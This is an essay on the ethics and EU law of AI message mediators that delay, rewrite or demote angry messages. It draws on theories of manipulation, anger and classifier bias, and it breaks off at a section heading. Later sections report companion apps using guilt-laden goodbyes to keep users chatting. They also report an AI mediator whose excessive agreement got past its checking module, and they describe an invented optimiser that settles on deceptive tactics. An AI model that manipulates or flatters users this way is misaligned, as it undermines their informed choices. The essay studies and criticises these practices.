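In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein proposed software much like the mediator in Ana's chat. Their Civility Check would detect an angry email and ask the sender, "do you really and truly want to send it?" A stronger version would hold the email until the sender asked again 24 hours later, though the sender might be able to skip the wait by solving an irritating maths problem. They argued that people send angry emails every hour of every day and soon regret them. *Sunstein's Libertarian Paternalism Is Really Just Paternalism*, a hostile blog post from April 2008, quotes the proposal and asks who would set the rules of civility, and whether the software would understand sarcasm between friends.

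An operator could defend well-meant friction, including the hidden kind, with this argument:

1. The friction prevents harm that the person would regret.
2. The person loses little freedom.
3. No gentler means works as well.
4. So the friction is permissible.

### Regret, freedom and gentler means

By appealing to regret, the operator can say that it is applying Ana's standards and not its own, because tomorrow she will wish she had waited. *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) offers a good objection, which is that manipulation replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders who lack critical information. The operator knows that Ana's message scored above a threshold, but not how many polite messages Ben has ignored. Ana might regret calling him a coward, but she might also regret keeping quiet again.

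The operator can reply that it needs to know only how most people in Ana's position come to feel. That would be fair if it had asked them, but few operators have. Even then, the answer would not apply to people the classifier flags by mistake. In the family chat of 1,000 messages described at the start, the classifier raised 67 flags, 18 of them correct. If the senders would have regretted half of those 18 messages, nine interventions spared somebody regret and 58 did not. That ratio might be acceptable when the intervention is an extra tap, but it would not justify secretly altering 58 messages.

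The claim about freedom looks weaker when the operator considers more than minutes or taps. The silent rewrite takes none of Ana's time, but it takes away her control over what she says to her brother. In the disguised delay, she is still free to ring Ben, but people can't make much use of an option when someone has hidden the reason for taking it. Small burdens also add up if an operator treats each one as negligible. Thaler and Sunstein's maths problem is already close to sludge, since a second tap would show equally well that the sender means it.

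An operator who only had to show that no gentler means works as well could often justify a hidden method. Twitter's open prompt cut offensive replies by 6.4 per cent, whereas a silent rewrite could remove nearly every insult that the classifier caught. By the same reasoning, doctors could lie to any patient who might refuse a good treatment, because lying works better than advice. The operator should instead have to show that no gentler means works well enough for what is at stake. For most family quarrels, an honestly labelled delay with a button to send at once would probably be enough. An operator who doubts this can try the honest version first, and would have a case for the hidden one only if the honest one failed and the harm was serious.

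Even if all three premises are true, the friction may still be impermissible. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that nudges that benefit people may still be undesirable on balance if they manipulate people in a way that undermines their autonomy. How much manipulation a benefit can excuse depends on how wrong manipulation is and why it is wrong.

### How wrong is manipulation?

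Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong regardless of the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where in a city she has hidden a bomb. Most people would think he did the right thing.

One way to allow for this case is to call manipulation pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it but other considerations may outweigh that reason. Another is to call it only presumptively wrong, meaning that in some circumstances nothing is wrong with it. If an honest method would also work, the interrogator has a moral reason to use it on the first view, but not on the second if the terrorist's plan cancels the presumption.

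The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. In her view, some manipulation, such as a footballer's feint, isn't wrong at all, because trickery is part of the game. Where nothing cancels the presumption that manipulation is wrong, it is pro tanto wrong, but preventing a great harm can outweigh the wrong if no less wrongful method is available.

Baron's view seems right for Ana's case. People don't join a family chat expecting to be tricked, so the presumption still applies, and the operator has to show both that the harm is great and that it had no better method. It might be able to show this if Ana had threatened Ben's life, but it could hardly do so for the insult "selfish coward".

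### Why is it wrong?

An operator who manipulates Ana may wrong her even if the manipulation helps her. People object to some manipulation even when it benefits them, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people.

A more popular explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. But manipulation can support someone's own decisions. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend has helped her keep to her decision, yet an honest way of helping would have been better. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can say that the friend undermined her autonomy for a moment but strengthened it overall. The operator could say the same about Ana only if she had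 resolved to stop insulting people, and it can't assume that she would have.

Sarah Buss denies that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She also thinks that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Critics can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in one sense, and that the manipulation people would welcome in courtship isn't the wrongful kind. Even if Buss is right, her argument gives the operator little defense, because there may be reasons other than autonomy to leave Ana's message alone.

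Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses people, turning their own ability to respond to reasons into a tool for the manipulator's ends. This account seems not to cover well-meant manipulation, which aims at the target's own happiness. Renzo replies that a kind manipulator has adopted your happiness as a goal without treating you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it: "I am still imposing my end on you."

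This is the most convincing explanation of why good intentions aren't enough to excuse manipulation. Ana may care more about telling Ben the truth than about a peaceful evening, and the operator has ranked those two things for her. But Renzo's view may be too strict about minor cases. If Ana's friends trick her into coming to her own surprise party, they too have decided what will make her happy, and hardly anyone would say they had wronged her.

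Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. In a Soziopolis summary of her article, she bases the wrong on rights against interference by others, which she distinguishes from any right against being prevented from acting autonomously. Applying her view would mean looking at particular claims that Ana and Ben have, for instance that the app should not send Ben its own words under his sister's name.

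Gibert's difficulty is finding such a right in every clearly wrongful case. Ana probably has no right to make Ben's phone buzz. If so, Gibert may have to say either that the unannounced demotion doesn't wrong Ana or that it infringes a less obvious right, such as a right not to be misled about whether a message has got through.

*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, points out that she takes her examples of innocent manipulation from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already disagree about which tactics are acceptable. The reply argues that it matters more whether manipulation is wrong by default. That is the practical issue for AI mediators, because the default determines whether the operator must justify a hidden intervention or users must prove that it wronged them.

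### A tactful aunt and a million conversations

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also thinks that much manipulation does good as a "social lubricant", helping people cooperate and understand each other where argument would fail or make things worse. One of his examples is using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that they can get on with other people.

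Relatives often soften what they pass on to each other. Suppose Ana complains to an aunt that Ben is a selfish coward, and the aunt rings Ben and says, "Your sister's worn out. I think she'd love to hear from you." The aunt has left out the insult to make peace, and most people would thank her. An operator might say the silent rewrite does the same.

Unlike an operator, the aunt speaks in her own name, so Ben knows he is hearing her version and can ask what Ana really said. Scale also matters. The aunt knows both of them, hears how Ben reacts and can ring Ana afterwards if it goes badly. An operator applies the same threshold and idea of politeness to everybody, and seldom learns what happened next. If it softens ten million messages a day and misjudges 1 per cent of them, it makes 100,000 mistakes a day, many of them the same.

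Cohen could answer that scale also multiplies the benefits, so the other 9.9 million messages may have spared people a quarrel. But those benefits depend partly on tact being occasional. Ben can still learn how angry his family is if only one relative softens what she passes on, but not if the same software softens every message he gets. Once he finds out, he also has less reason to believe the messages that were kind to begin with. Graff argues that social media algorithms may erode the abilities people need to recognise good reasons. The same could happen to people who rarely had to deal with anyone's anger, though nobody has tested this with AI mediators.

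None of this refutes Cohen, who accepts that manipulation is often morally bad and denies only that it is inherently so. He could agree that an operator shouldn't do to millions of people what an aunt may do to one nephew. Even if Cohen is right about the aunt, there is a good reason to keep a presumption against manipulation by operators, because the operator has the records that would show whether its hidden interventions help, while the people in the conversations don't know there is anything to look for.

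### Helping Ana or protecting Ben

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Holding Ana's message is paternalistic towards her if the aim is to spare her regret, but not if the aim is to spare Ben an insult. Protecting someone else may also justify more interference, since people can take risks with their own friendships but have no right to threaten others. An operator may openly block a death threat, for example, though this restricts the sender far more than a ten-minute wait. Failing to act can also be a fault. Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess and gives letting a drunk guest drive home as an example of the opposite vice.

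Protecting Ben doesn't make a method less manipulative, though. The interrogator who saves a city still manipulates the terrorist. A false status on Ana's screen deceives her just as much when the operator acts for Ben's sake as when it acts for hers. Protecting Ben gives the operator a stronger justification for the same manipulation, but the operator still has to explain why it couldn't have protected him openly, by telling Ana that the app won't deliver her message as written.

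Protecting someone can also be paternalistic. Ben is an adult, and he hasn't asked anyone to hide his sister's anger from him. An operator that hides it for his own good has decided for him what he can bear to know. The operator may also be wrong about what is good for him, since hiding toxic posts made readers lonelier in the Warwick experiment.

Operators often say that friction saves both senders from regret and recipients from hurt. These two claims need different evidence. An operator has to ask senders the next day whether they are glad they waited, and ask recipients whether they would rather have seen the message.

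### When the anger is justified

Anger is sometimes the right response, but so far the argument has treated it as a problem to manage. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union in which the writer James Baldwin spoke in anger about what America had done to its black citizens. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, didn't dispute the history but argued that anger would only make things worse for black people.

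Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes things worse. She asks whether it can still be apt, meaning a fitting response to how things are. In private life, people see at once that whether anger makes things worse and whether it is apt are different questions. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will just make me cheat more" gives his partner another reason to be angry.

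On her account, anger is apt only if it responds to a real moral violation, not just a disappointment. The angry person must also know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. If Ben has left his sister to care for their mother alone for months, Ana's anger may well meet these conditions. But if she is angry because he didn't ring after the fall, when nobody had told him about it, that part of her anger is a mistake. Srinivasan is inclined to call such anger excusable but not apt. The message is the same either way, so a classifier that reads only the message can't distinguish apt anger from excusable anger.

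Other philosophers would count more anger as apt. In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) rejects Srinivasan's requirement that a person be angry because of the fact that justifies the anger.

If Ana's anger is apt, calming her makes her feelings fit the facts less well. Under versions of the trickery account that use an objective standard, this counts against the operator, even if it meant well. Repetition could make the effect stronger. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. An app that always delays Ana's angry messages and delivers her calm ones at once might train her in much the same way.

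The operator can answer that Ana may feel as angry as she likes, and that it only wants her to express her anger differently. Srinivasan considers a similar reply and argues that for many people, depending on how they grew up, a raised voice or a hard stare is part of being angry, so they can't keep the feeling and drop the behaviour. Her argument is less persuasive for text messages, because Ana can sit furious with the phone in her hand for ten minutes without sending anything.

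Srinivasan's other point is harder for the operator to answer. She says that anger is also a way of communicating, one that calls on other people to recognise a wrong. People who say they are disappointed imply that they wish something hadn't happened, while people who say they are angry imply that the other person shouldn't have done it. The silent rewrite turns Ana's accusation into "I was upset not to hear from you", which expresses disappointment. Ben learns that his sister is sad, but not that she thinks he has done wrong. So the operator has changed what Ana said as well as how she said it.

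Calming down can also make anger more accurate, because anger about one thing tends to spill over onto another. Srinivasan cites the philosopher Glen Pettigrove, who draws on psychological studies to suggest that someone who is angry about work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and also more likely to believe that the cat deserves it. If half of Ana's fury comes from a long day and a rude pharmacist, calming down would bring her feelings about Ben closer to the facts. Whether a pause brings her feelings closer to the facts or further from them depends on how angry she has reason to be, which Ana can judge far better than the operator. This favours an open prompt such as "Is this what you want Ben to know?" over any method that tries to calm her without asking.

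Operators can also make anger less useful. Srinivasan argues that how much anger harms people who suffer injustice depends largely on how others treat them when they show it. She calls it affective injustice when people must choose between apt anger and improving their situation. A platform that demotes angry posts forces this choice on its users. Fewer people see a furious post about police violence than a mild one, and observers may then conclude that fury achieves nothing. Cherry (2022), in *Political Anger*, similarly urges philosophers to consider the injustices and burdens of telling people to moderate their anger.

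### Whose messages get flagged

Classifiers burden some groups more than others. Much of the early evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that more than 30 million people speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect. When the researchers told human raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters labelled fewer tweets offensive, so part of the bias came from the people who supplied the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

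Mock insults, like dialect, can inflate toxicity scores. In 2021, a third team found that a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a sign of solidarity, but the software scored them as hostile. The same error could occur in Ana's chat, because brothers and sisters also insult each other fondly.

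Later systems have similar faults. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used open toxicity model and found that it scored African American English, on average, 1.8 times as high as standard American English. Ghimire stresses that the harm comes through the threshold. An operator that treats every message above 0.8 alike appears neutral, but more harmless messages in African American English will cross that line. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, but often missed implicit hate speech.

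Large language models have reduced some of these errors without removing them. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. Two of the systems were current models built to screen messages in many languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

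*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined whom a message is about rather than how its author writes. It put the names of seven protected groups into the same 421 sentence templates and found that language models did not apply the same standard to each group.

A mediator that rewrites a message to remove an insult might also remove the sender's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight language models. All six tended to rate standard American English as the more likely continuation, even when the preceding text was in African American English. The bias was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The paper also reduced the bias by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, which helped about twice as much as the best alternative.

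These differences weaken the argument from good purpose, because the people interrupted may not be the people who benefit. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages in one dialect and 10 per cent in another. If two people, one writing in each dialect, each send 40 harmless messages a day, the first can expect two needless interruptions and the second four. Neither has written anything to regret, and an average across all users would hide this difference.

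The operator can't fix this just by raising the threshold for the second dialect because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, lower sensitivity also gives its speakers less protection from real abuse. The operator needs a classifier that understands them better. With the open prompt, speakers can at least compare experiences and complain. If the app silently rewrites or demotes their messages, only the operator can discover that it treats them worse, and only by counting the app's mistakes separately for each group.

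## Can a system manipulate when nobody intended it?

In all four versions of Ana's message, somebody working for the operator chose what the app would do. Many operators now leave that choice to software. They set a goal, such as fewer hostile messages, and a program tests different wordings and delays and keeps whichever works best. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses website-testing tools that automatically put the winning design into use. An owner who cares only about sales may end up with a manipulative page that nobody deliberately designed.

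Many definitions of manipulation, including those of Susser and colleagues, Gorin, Noggle and Renzo, refer to what the influencer intends or believes. They are hard to apply to a program that adjusts a delay to raise a score, because the program may have no intentions or beliefs. If an employee would have manipulated Ana by choosing the same delay, we have to decide whether the program manipulated her, the operator did, or nobody did.

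### How a score selects a tactic

The following example and all its figures are invented. An app tests three responses to drafts that its classifier flags as hostile:

- The stated reason is a notice that says "They may stop reading at the insult."
- The guilt appeal is a notice that says "Is this how you treat people who love you?"
- The unexplained hold greys out the Send button for twenty seconds without saying why.

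The operator has set the program to get as many edits as possible. The program begins by choosing among the three responses at random. After 300 flagged drafts, 100 for each response, senders have edited about 20 drafts after the stated reason, 35 after the guilt appeal and 45 after the hold. From then on, the program mostly uses the hold. At these rates, over the next 10,000 drafts, the hold would produce about 4,500 edits and the stated reason about 2,000.

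The program counts each changed message as one edit and doesn't record why the sender changed it. One sender may have used the twenty seconds to calm down, while another may have thought the app was rejecting the message and changed words until the button worked.

Now suppose the operator asks senders the next day whether they still prefer the edited version, and counts only the edits they endorse.

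| Response | Edits per 100 drafts | Share of edits endorsed the next day | Endorsed edits per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Guilt appeal | 35 | 40% | 14 |
| Unexplained hold | 45 | 20% | 9 |

The program now selects the stated reason. It would select the hold again only if senders endorsed more than 40 per cent of the edits the hold produced, since 40 per cent of 45 is 18. Real endorsement rates might be that high, but an operator that counts only edits can't tell.

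Endorsement isn't a perfect measure either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained on human feedback, including approval, could improve its score by manipulating the people who give that feedback. A program scored on endorsement might settle on a notice that flatters Ana for being the bigger person, because people tend to say yes after being flattered. She might even be sincere, like the people who thought the slanted writing suggestions were balanced. The score also doesn't take Ben into account.

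Limiting what the program can try is safer. Carroll and colleagues mention restricting a system's actions as one way to remove its incentive to influence people harmfully. If the guilt appeal and the hold aren't among the options, the program can't select them, however well they would score. Limiting the options is harder when a language model writes the notices, because its options include anything it can write.

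### Does manipulation require intent?

On the strictest view, there is no manipulation without intent, which reserves the word for acts that somebody can be blamed for. But then the hold is manipulative if an employee picks it because it confuses people, and not if a program picks it because it produces edits, although Ana faces the same grey button either way. An operator could avoid the charge by automating the decision. Graff would explain what is wrong with algorithmic curation without calling it manipulation.

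At the other extreme, manipulation might require no intention at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

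But a definition of manipulation that simply drops intention covers too much. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post about work by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives the example of Daniel, in whom someone triggers a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but that person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues are optimistic that an intention-free account can be revised to exclude such cases. One possible revision would require that the influence persist because it works. This would exclude the effect on Daniel, which is an accident, but include the program, which keeps using the hold because it has produced edits before.

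A compromise is that only beings with intentions manipulate in the full sense, and machines do so in a looser one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Pepp and colleagues, and reports that the philosopher Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". The view fits how people talk about their social media feeds, but it doesn't settle whether the moral objections to manipulation also apply to the looser kind. Some clearly do. If the objection to the hold is that it gets Ana to change her message without giving her a reason, that objection applies whether a person or a program selected the hold.

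Carroll and colleagues suggest a way to speak of intent in software without assuming that it has a mind, and they distinguish intent from incentive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward in training, though it may never act on that incentive, for example because it has too little data. By their definition, it has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. The program in the example has an incentive to use the hold and acts on it, but it only compares totals. A language model that was told to get more edits, and worked out that making senders feel guilty would achieve this, would be a much better candidate for intent.

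What goes on inside the software matters less on Baron's view. She thinks a manipulator needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness", meaning the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about how, and needn't be aware of having this aim. The operator in the example fits this description, because it wants senders to edit their drafts and has let a program choose the method without asking how it works. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably.

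Recklessness depends on what the operator could have known. On the first day of the trial, the operator might be surprised that an unexplained hold works better than a stated reason. After a month of records showing the same result, the operator can't claim that nobody chose the hold, because by then it has chosen to keep the hold. Baron's view is less helpful when an operator has made every reasonable check and the program still finds a manipulative tactic nobody could have foreseen.

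### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk's account covers that case. He holds that an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain why the influencer used that method. He first called this carelessness, but the word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*. Iago, for example, plans with great care and is indifferent only to whether Othello sees what he really has reason to believe.

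Klenk also allows the aim to be a system's function rather than anybody's intention. On this reading, a recommender system's "watch next video" option is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to. The hold's function is likewise to produce edits, so it counts as manipulative even if nobody at the company knows the program is using it.

On this account, nobody can tell whether a message is manipulative just by reading it. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. He suggests comparing the method the influencer used with the one they would have used if they had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference between the two is a sign that the influencer was indifferent to revealing reasons. In the example, a program designed to show senders reasons would be unlikely to use a grey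 button with no explanation.

The account is harder to apply when an indifferent process selects a notice that happens to be accurate. Suppose the program tries hundreds of sentences and picks "They may not know what happened yet" only because it produces the most edits. Ana reads it and realises that perhaps nobody told Ben about the fall. She deletes the insult and asks him. By Klenk's definition the notice is manipulative, because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the program chose it. Yet it gave her a true and relevant reason, and she acted on it.

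*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers a partial defence. Klenk imagines that Othello's wife really has been unfaithful, so that Othello's belief is true but he can still complain about how Iago led him to it. The comparison with Ana is weak because Iago planted misleading evidence, whereas Ana read a true sentence that bore directly on her decision. Klenk's own comparison of methods would also give her no grounds for complaint, since a program designed to reveal reasons might have chosen the same sentence.

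Klenk also distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, which he defines as behaviour explained by an injustice. He might therefore say that the operator acted manipulatively even though Ana wasn't manipulated. But he treats Iago's disregard for Othello's reasons as an injustice in itself, so he may have to say that Ana was manipulated. It seems more plausible that the operator got lucky. The process could just as easily have selected the guilt appeal, which is a good reason to criticise the process but not the notice Ana read.

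In the opposite case, a team writes a notice carefully but gets it wrong. Suppose the team interviews families, reads the available research and writes "Most people stop reading at the first insult." Ana edits her message for that reason, and a better study later shows that most people read to the end. Klenk's account implies that the team didn't manipulate her, since it chose the sentence to give her a reason. This seems right, because a doctor who gives outdated advice in good faith misinforms patients without manipulating them. But if the team learns of the new study and keeps the notice because it still produces edits, the notice becomes manipulative even though its wording is the same.

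The account's main weakness is that it may cover too much. Klenk acknowledges that it might make generative AI manipulative by its nature, which would erase any distinction between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Even the program scored on endorsed edits would seem to count as manipulative, because it chooses which reason to state based on how that choice affects its score. The operator could avoid this by letting the program choose only among notices that people have written to give senders accurate reasons. Each notice would then be available because it was written to reveal reasons, and the score would decide only which one to show.

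### Steering each person differently

The program in the example responds to everyone in the same way, but it could also learn what works on each sender. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term *hypernudge* for steering that software continually adjusts to each person, using data about how that person and others have behaved. Unlike a canteen shelf, which is the same for every customer, a hypernudge can vary between people and from day to day.

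Suppose the senders in the example fall into two equal groups. The first group edits 60 per cent of drafts after the guilt appeal and 25 per cent after the hold. The second edits 10 per cent after the guilt appeal and 65 per cent after the hold. The averages are still 35 per cent for the guilt appeal and 45 per cent for the hold, so a program that treats everyone alike uses the hold. A program that can tell the groups apart uses the guilt appeal on the first and the hold on the second, which raises the overall edit rate from 45 to 62.5 per cent.

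The people in the first group may be the most conscientious, such as a woman who looks after her mother and already worries that she isn't doing enough. The program has found and exploited the kind of weak point Susser and colleagues' definition refers to, though nobody at the company looked for one in Ana or knows she has it. Comparing her experience with Ben's wouldn't help her much either, because he might never see a guilt appeal.

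Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that optimises over a long period has more opportunities to change people, as when a recommender gradually shifts someone's habits to keep them engaged. An app scored on how few insults Ana sends over a year could do equally well by making her kinder or by making her write to her brother less often.

### Emotional goodbyes from companion apps

Companion apps offer conversations with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

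In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used no such tactics, so these replies aren't inevitable.

In the next experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell and 0.93 after "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," drew 3.60 further messages and kept people chatting for 98 seconds, compared with 16 after the neutral farewell. Curiosity explained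 part of this effect, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of people who kept writing after one of the five emotional replies, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

In a later experiment, people rated all five emotional replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. But the "one more thing" reply made them no more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. An operator that relies on complaints might therefore never learn of its most effective tactic, and a program that selected replies by weighing longer chats against lost customers would tend to favour it.

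De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or some other source, and whether the designers know about them. The study therefore doesn't prove that software developed the tactics by itself. These questions matter a great deal if manipulation requires intent, but much less on Klenk's account, provided the replies serve to keep people chatting and not to show them a reason to stay.

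### An AI mediator that agreed too much

The unwanted influence in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) seems to have been unintended. Bergen and Kraus built an AI to prepare people for mediation by talking through the dispute with each of them. Thirty-eight students prepared for a simulated quarrel between housemates over chores, noise and guests, 20 with the AI and 18 with professional human mediators.

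The AI affirmed what students said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. Students also rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign of hardening positions, the opposite of what such preparation is meant to achieve. The groups were small, and the AI differed from the human mediators in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the affirmation caused the rise.

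To prevent empty praise, the researchers had instructed a second AI module to check each message before the student saw it and reject any that merely validated the student. It rejected only 2.6 per cent. Most of the affirming messages were acceptable individually, but there were too many of them. An operator that reviews notices one at a time could miss the same kind of pattern.

Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and challenge vague answers and made the checking module stricter. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. They don't report whether these students' positions softened.

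The original AI had significantly increased students' trust in the mediator. With the revised one, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. The two versions weren't compared directly, so this is weak evidence that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them. If they do, an operator that scores its mediator on trust could bring the flattery back without meaning to.

The system also collected the kind of information a hypernudge needs. Another of its modules used a conversation of 8 to 10 minutes to estimate each student's priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate, then personalised its guidance to match. Its typical error in inferring students' preferences was 36 per cent smaller than the human mediators'. A mediator can use such knowledge to help someone say what matters to them, but a program scored only on edits could use it to find out whether guilt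 or a grey button is better at getting Ana to edit.

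## What does the law forbid and require?

Under European Union law, a system can manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. The two EU laws that matter most for AI mediators are the *EU AI Act* (2024), which regulates AI systems in general, and the *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates companies that carry, store or display what people write online.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

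Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but left the manipulation ban unchanged. Companies that break the manipulation ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

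The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. Distorting people's behaviour is the objective of the technique or its effect.
3. The distortion is material, so that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The technique does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
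5. The result causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published its official interpretation of these conditions in February 2025, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

The disguised delay arguably meets the first four conditions. Under the guidelines, presenting false information is a deceptive technique if it is meant to deceive people and influence their behaviour, or has that effect. The word "sending" misleads Ana in this way. An informed decision requires knowing the available options, and Ana doesn't know that she could ring Ben before the message reaches him. The operator could reply that ten minutes of ignorance doesn't impair her decision "appreciably", which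 the Commission takes to mean substantially.

The ban can cover a technique even when it is used openly. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. A strong enough guilt appeal could qualify, but a notice that most people dismiss with one tap would not.

The European Commission applies the phrase "purposefully manipulative" to techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It says the ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate from their training data, or because manipulation gets better human feedback. Despite the word "purposefully", this reading is closer to Klenk's account, in which a system's function can make it manipulative, than to definitions that require intention. A system whose manipulation is merely incidental falls outside the ban if its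 maker took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

### Why most friction falls below the harm threshold

The fifth condition excludes most friction in conversations. According to the European Commission, significant harm means a significant adverse effect on someone's physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the bans because they carry the Act's highest fines.

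A ten-minute wait or a softened insult would rarely do that much harm. Scale is relevant, but under the guidelines the effect on individuals must always be material and significant, so an operator could slightly mislead millions of people every day without breaking this ban.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They place it outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. They list it among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, which leaves open the possibility that well-meant influence can be manipulative. Complying with Article 5 therefore doesn't prove that an operator respects its users.

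Ana's case could cross the threshold if the insult came with urgent news. Suppose she had added that their mother had hit her head and asked Ben, who was nearby, to check on her. The app demotes the message, Ana assumes Ben is on his way, and nobody visits until morning. The law counts harm to third parties, and an operator could foresee that some angry messages contain emergencies. A regulator would still have to show that the demotion was deceptive and that it probably made the injury worse.

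Psychological harm is harder to assess. Under the guidelines, it can build up over time, so a filter that made people lonelier, as the one in the Warwick experiment did, might eventually qualify. No decision has settled whether it would. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Article 5 bans.

### What the transparency duties add

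Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

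These duties give Ben little protection. When he reads a message under Ana's name, he is not interacting with an AI in the ordinary sense, and a family message is not a publication on a matter of public interest. The marking rule may apply to the silent rewrite, but the mark can be one that software detects and Ben never sees.

The marking rule also has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Removing a swear word would probably qualify. The silent rewrite removes Ana's accusation, so the operator would have difficulty arguing that it is a minor edit.

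### Demotion, ranking and deceptive design

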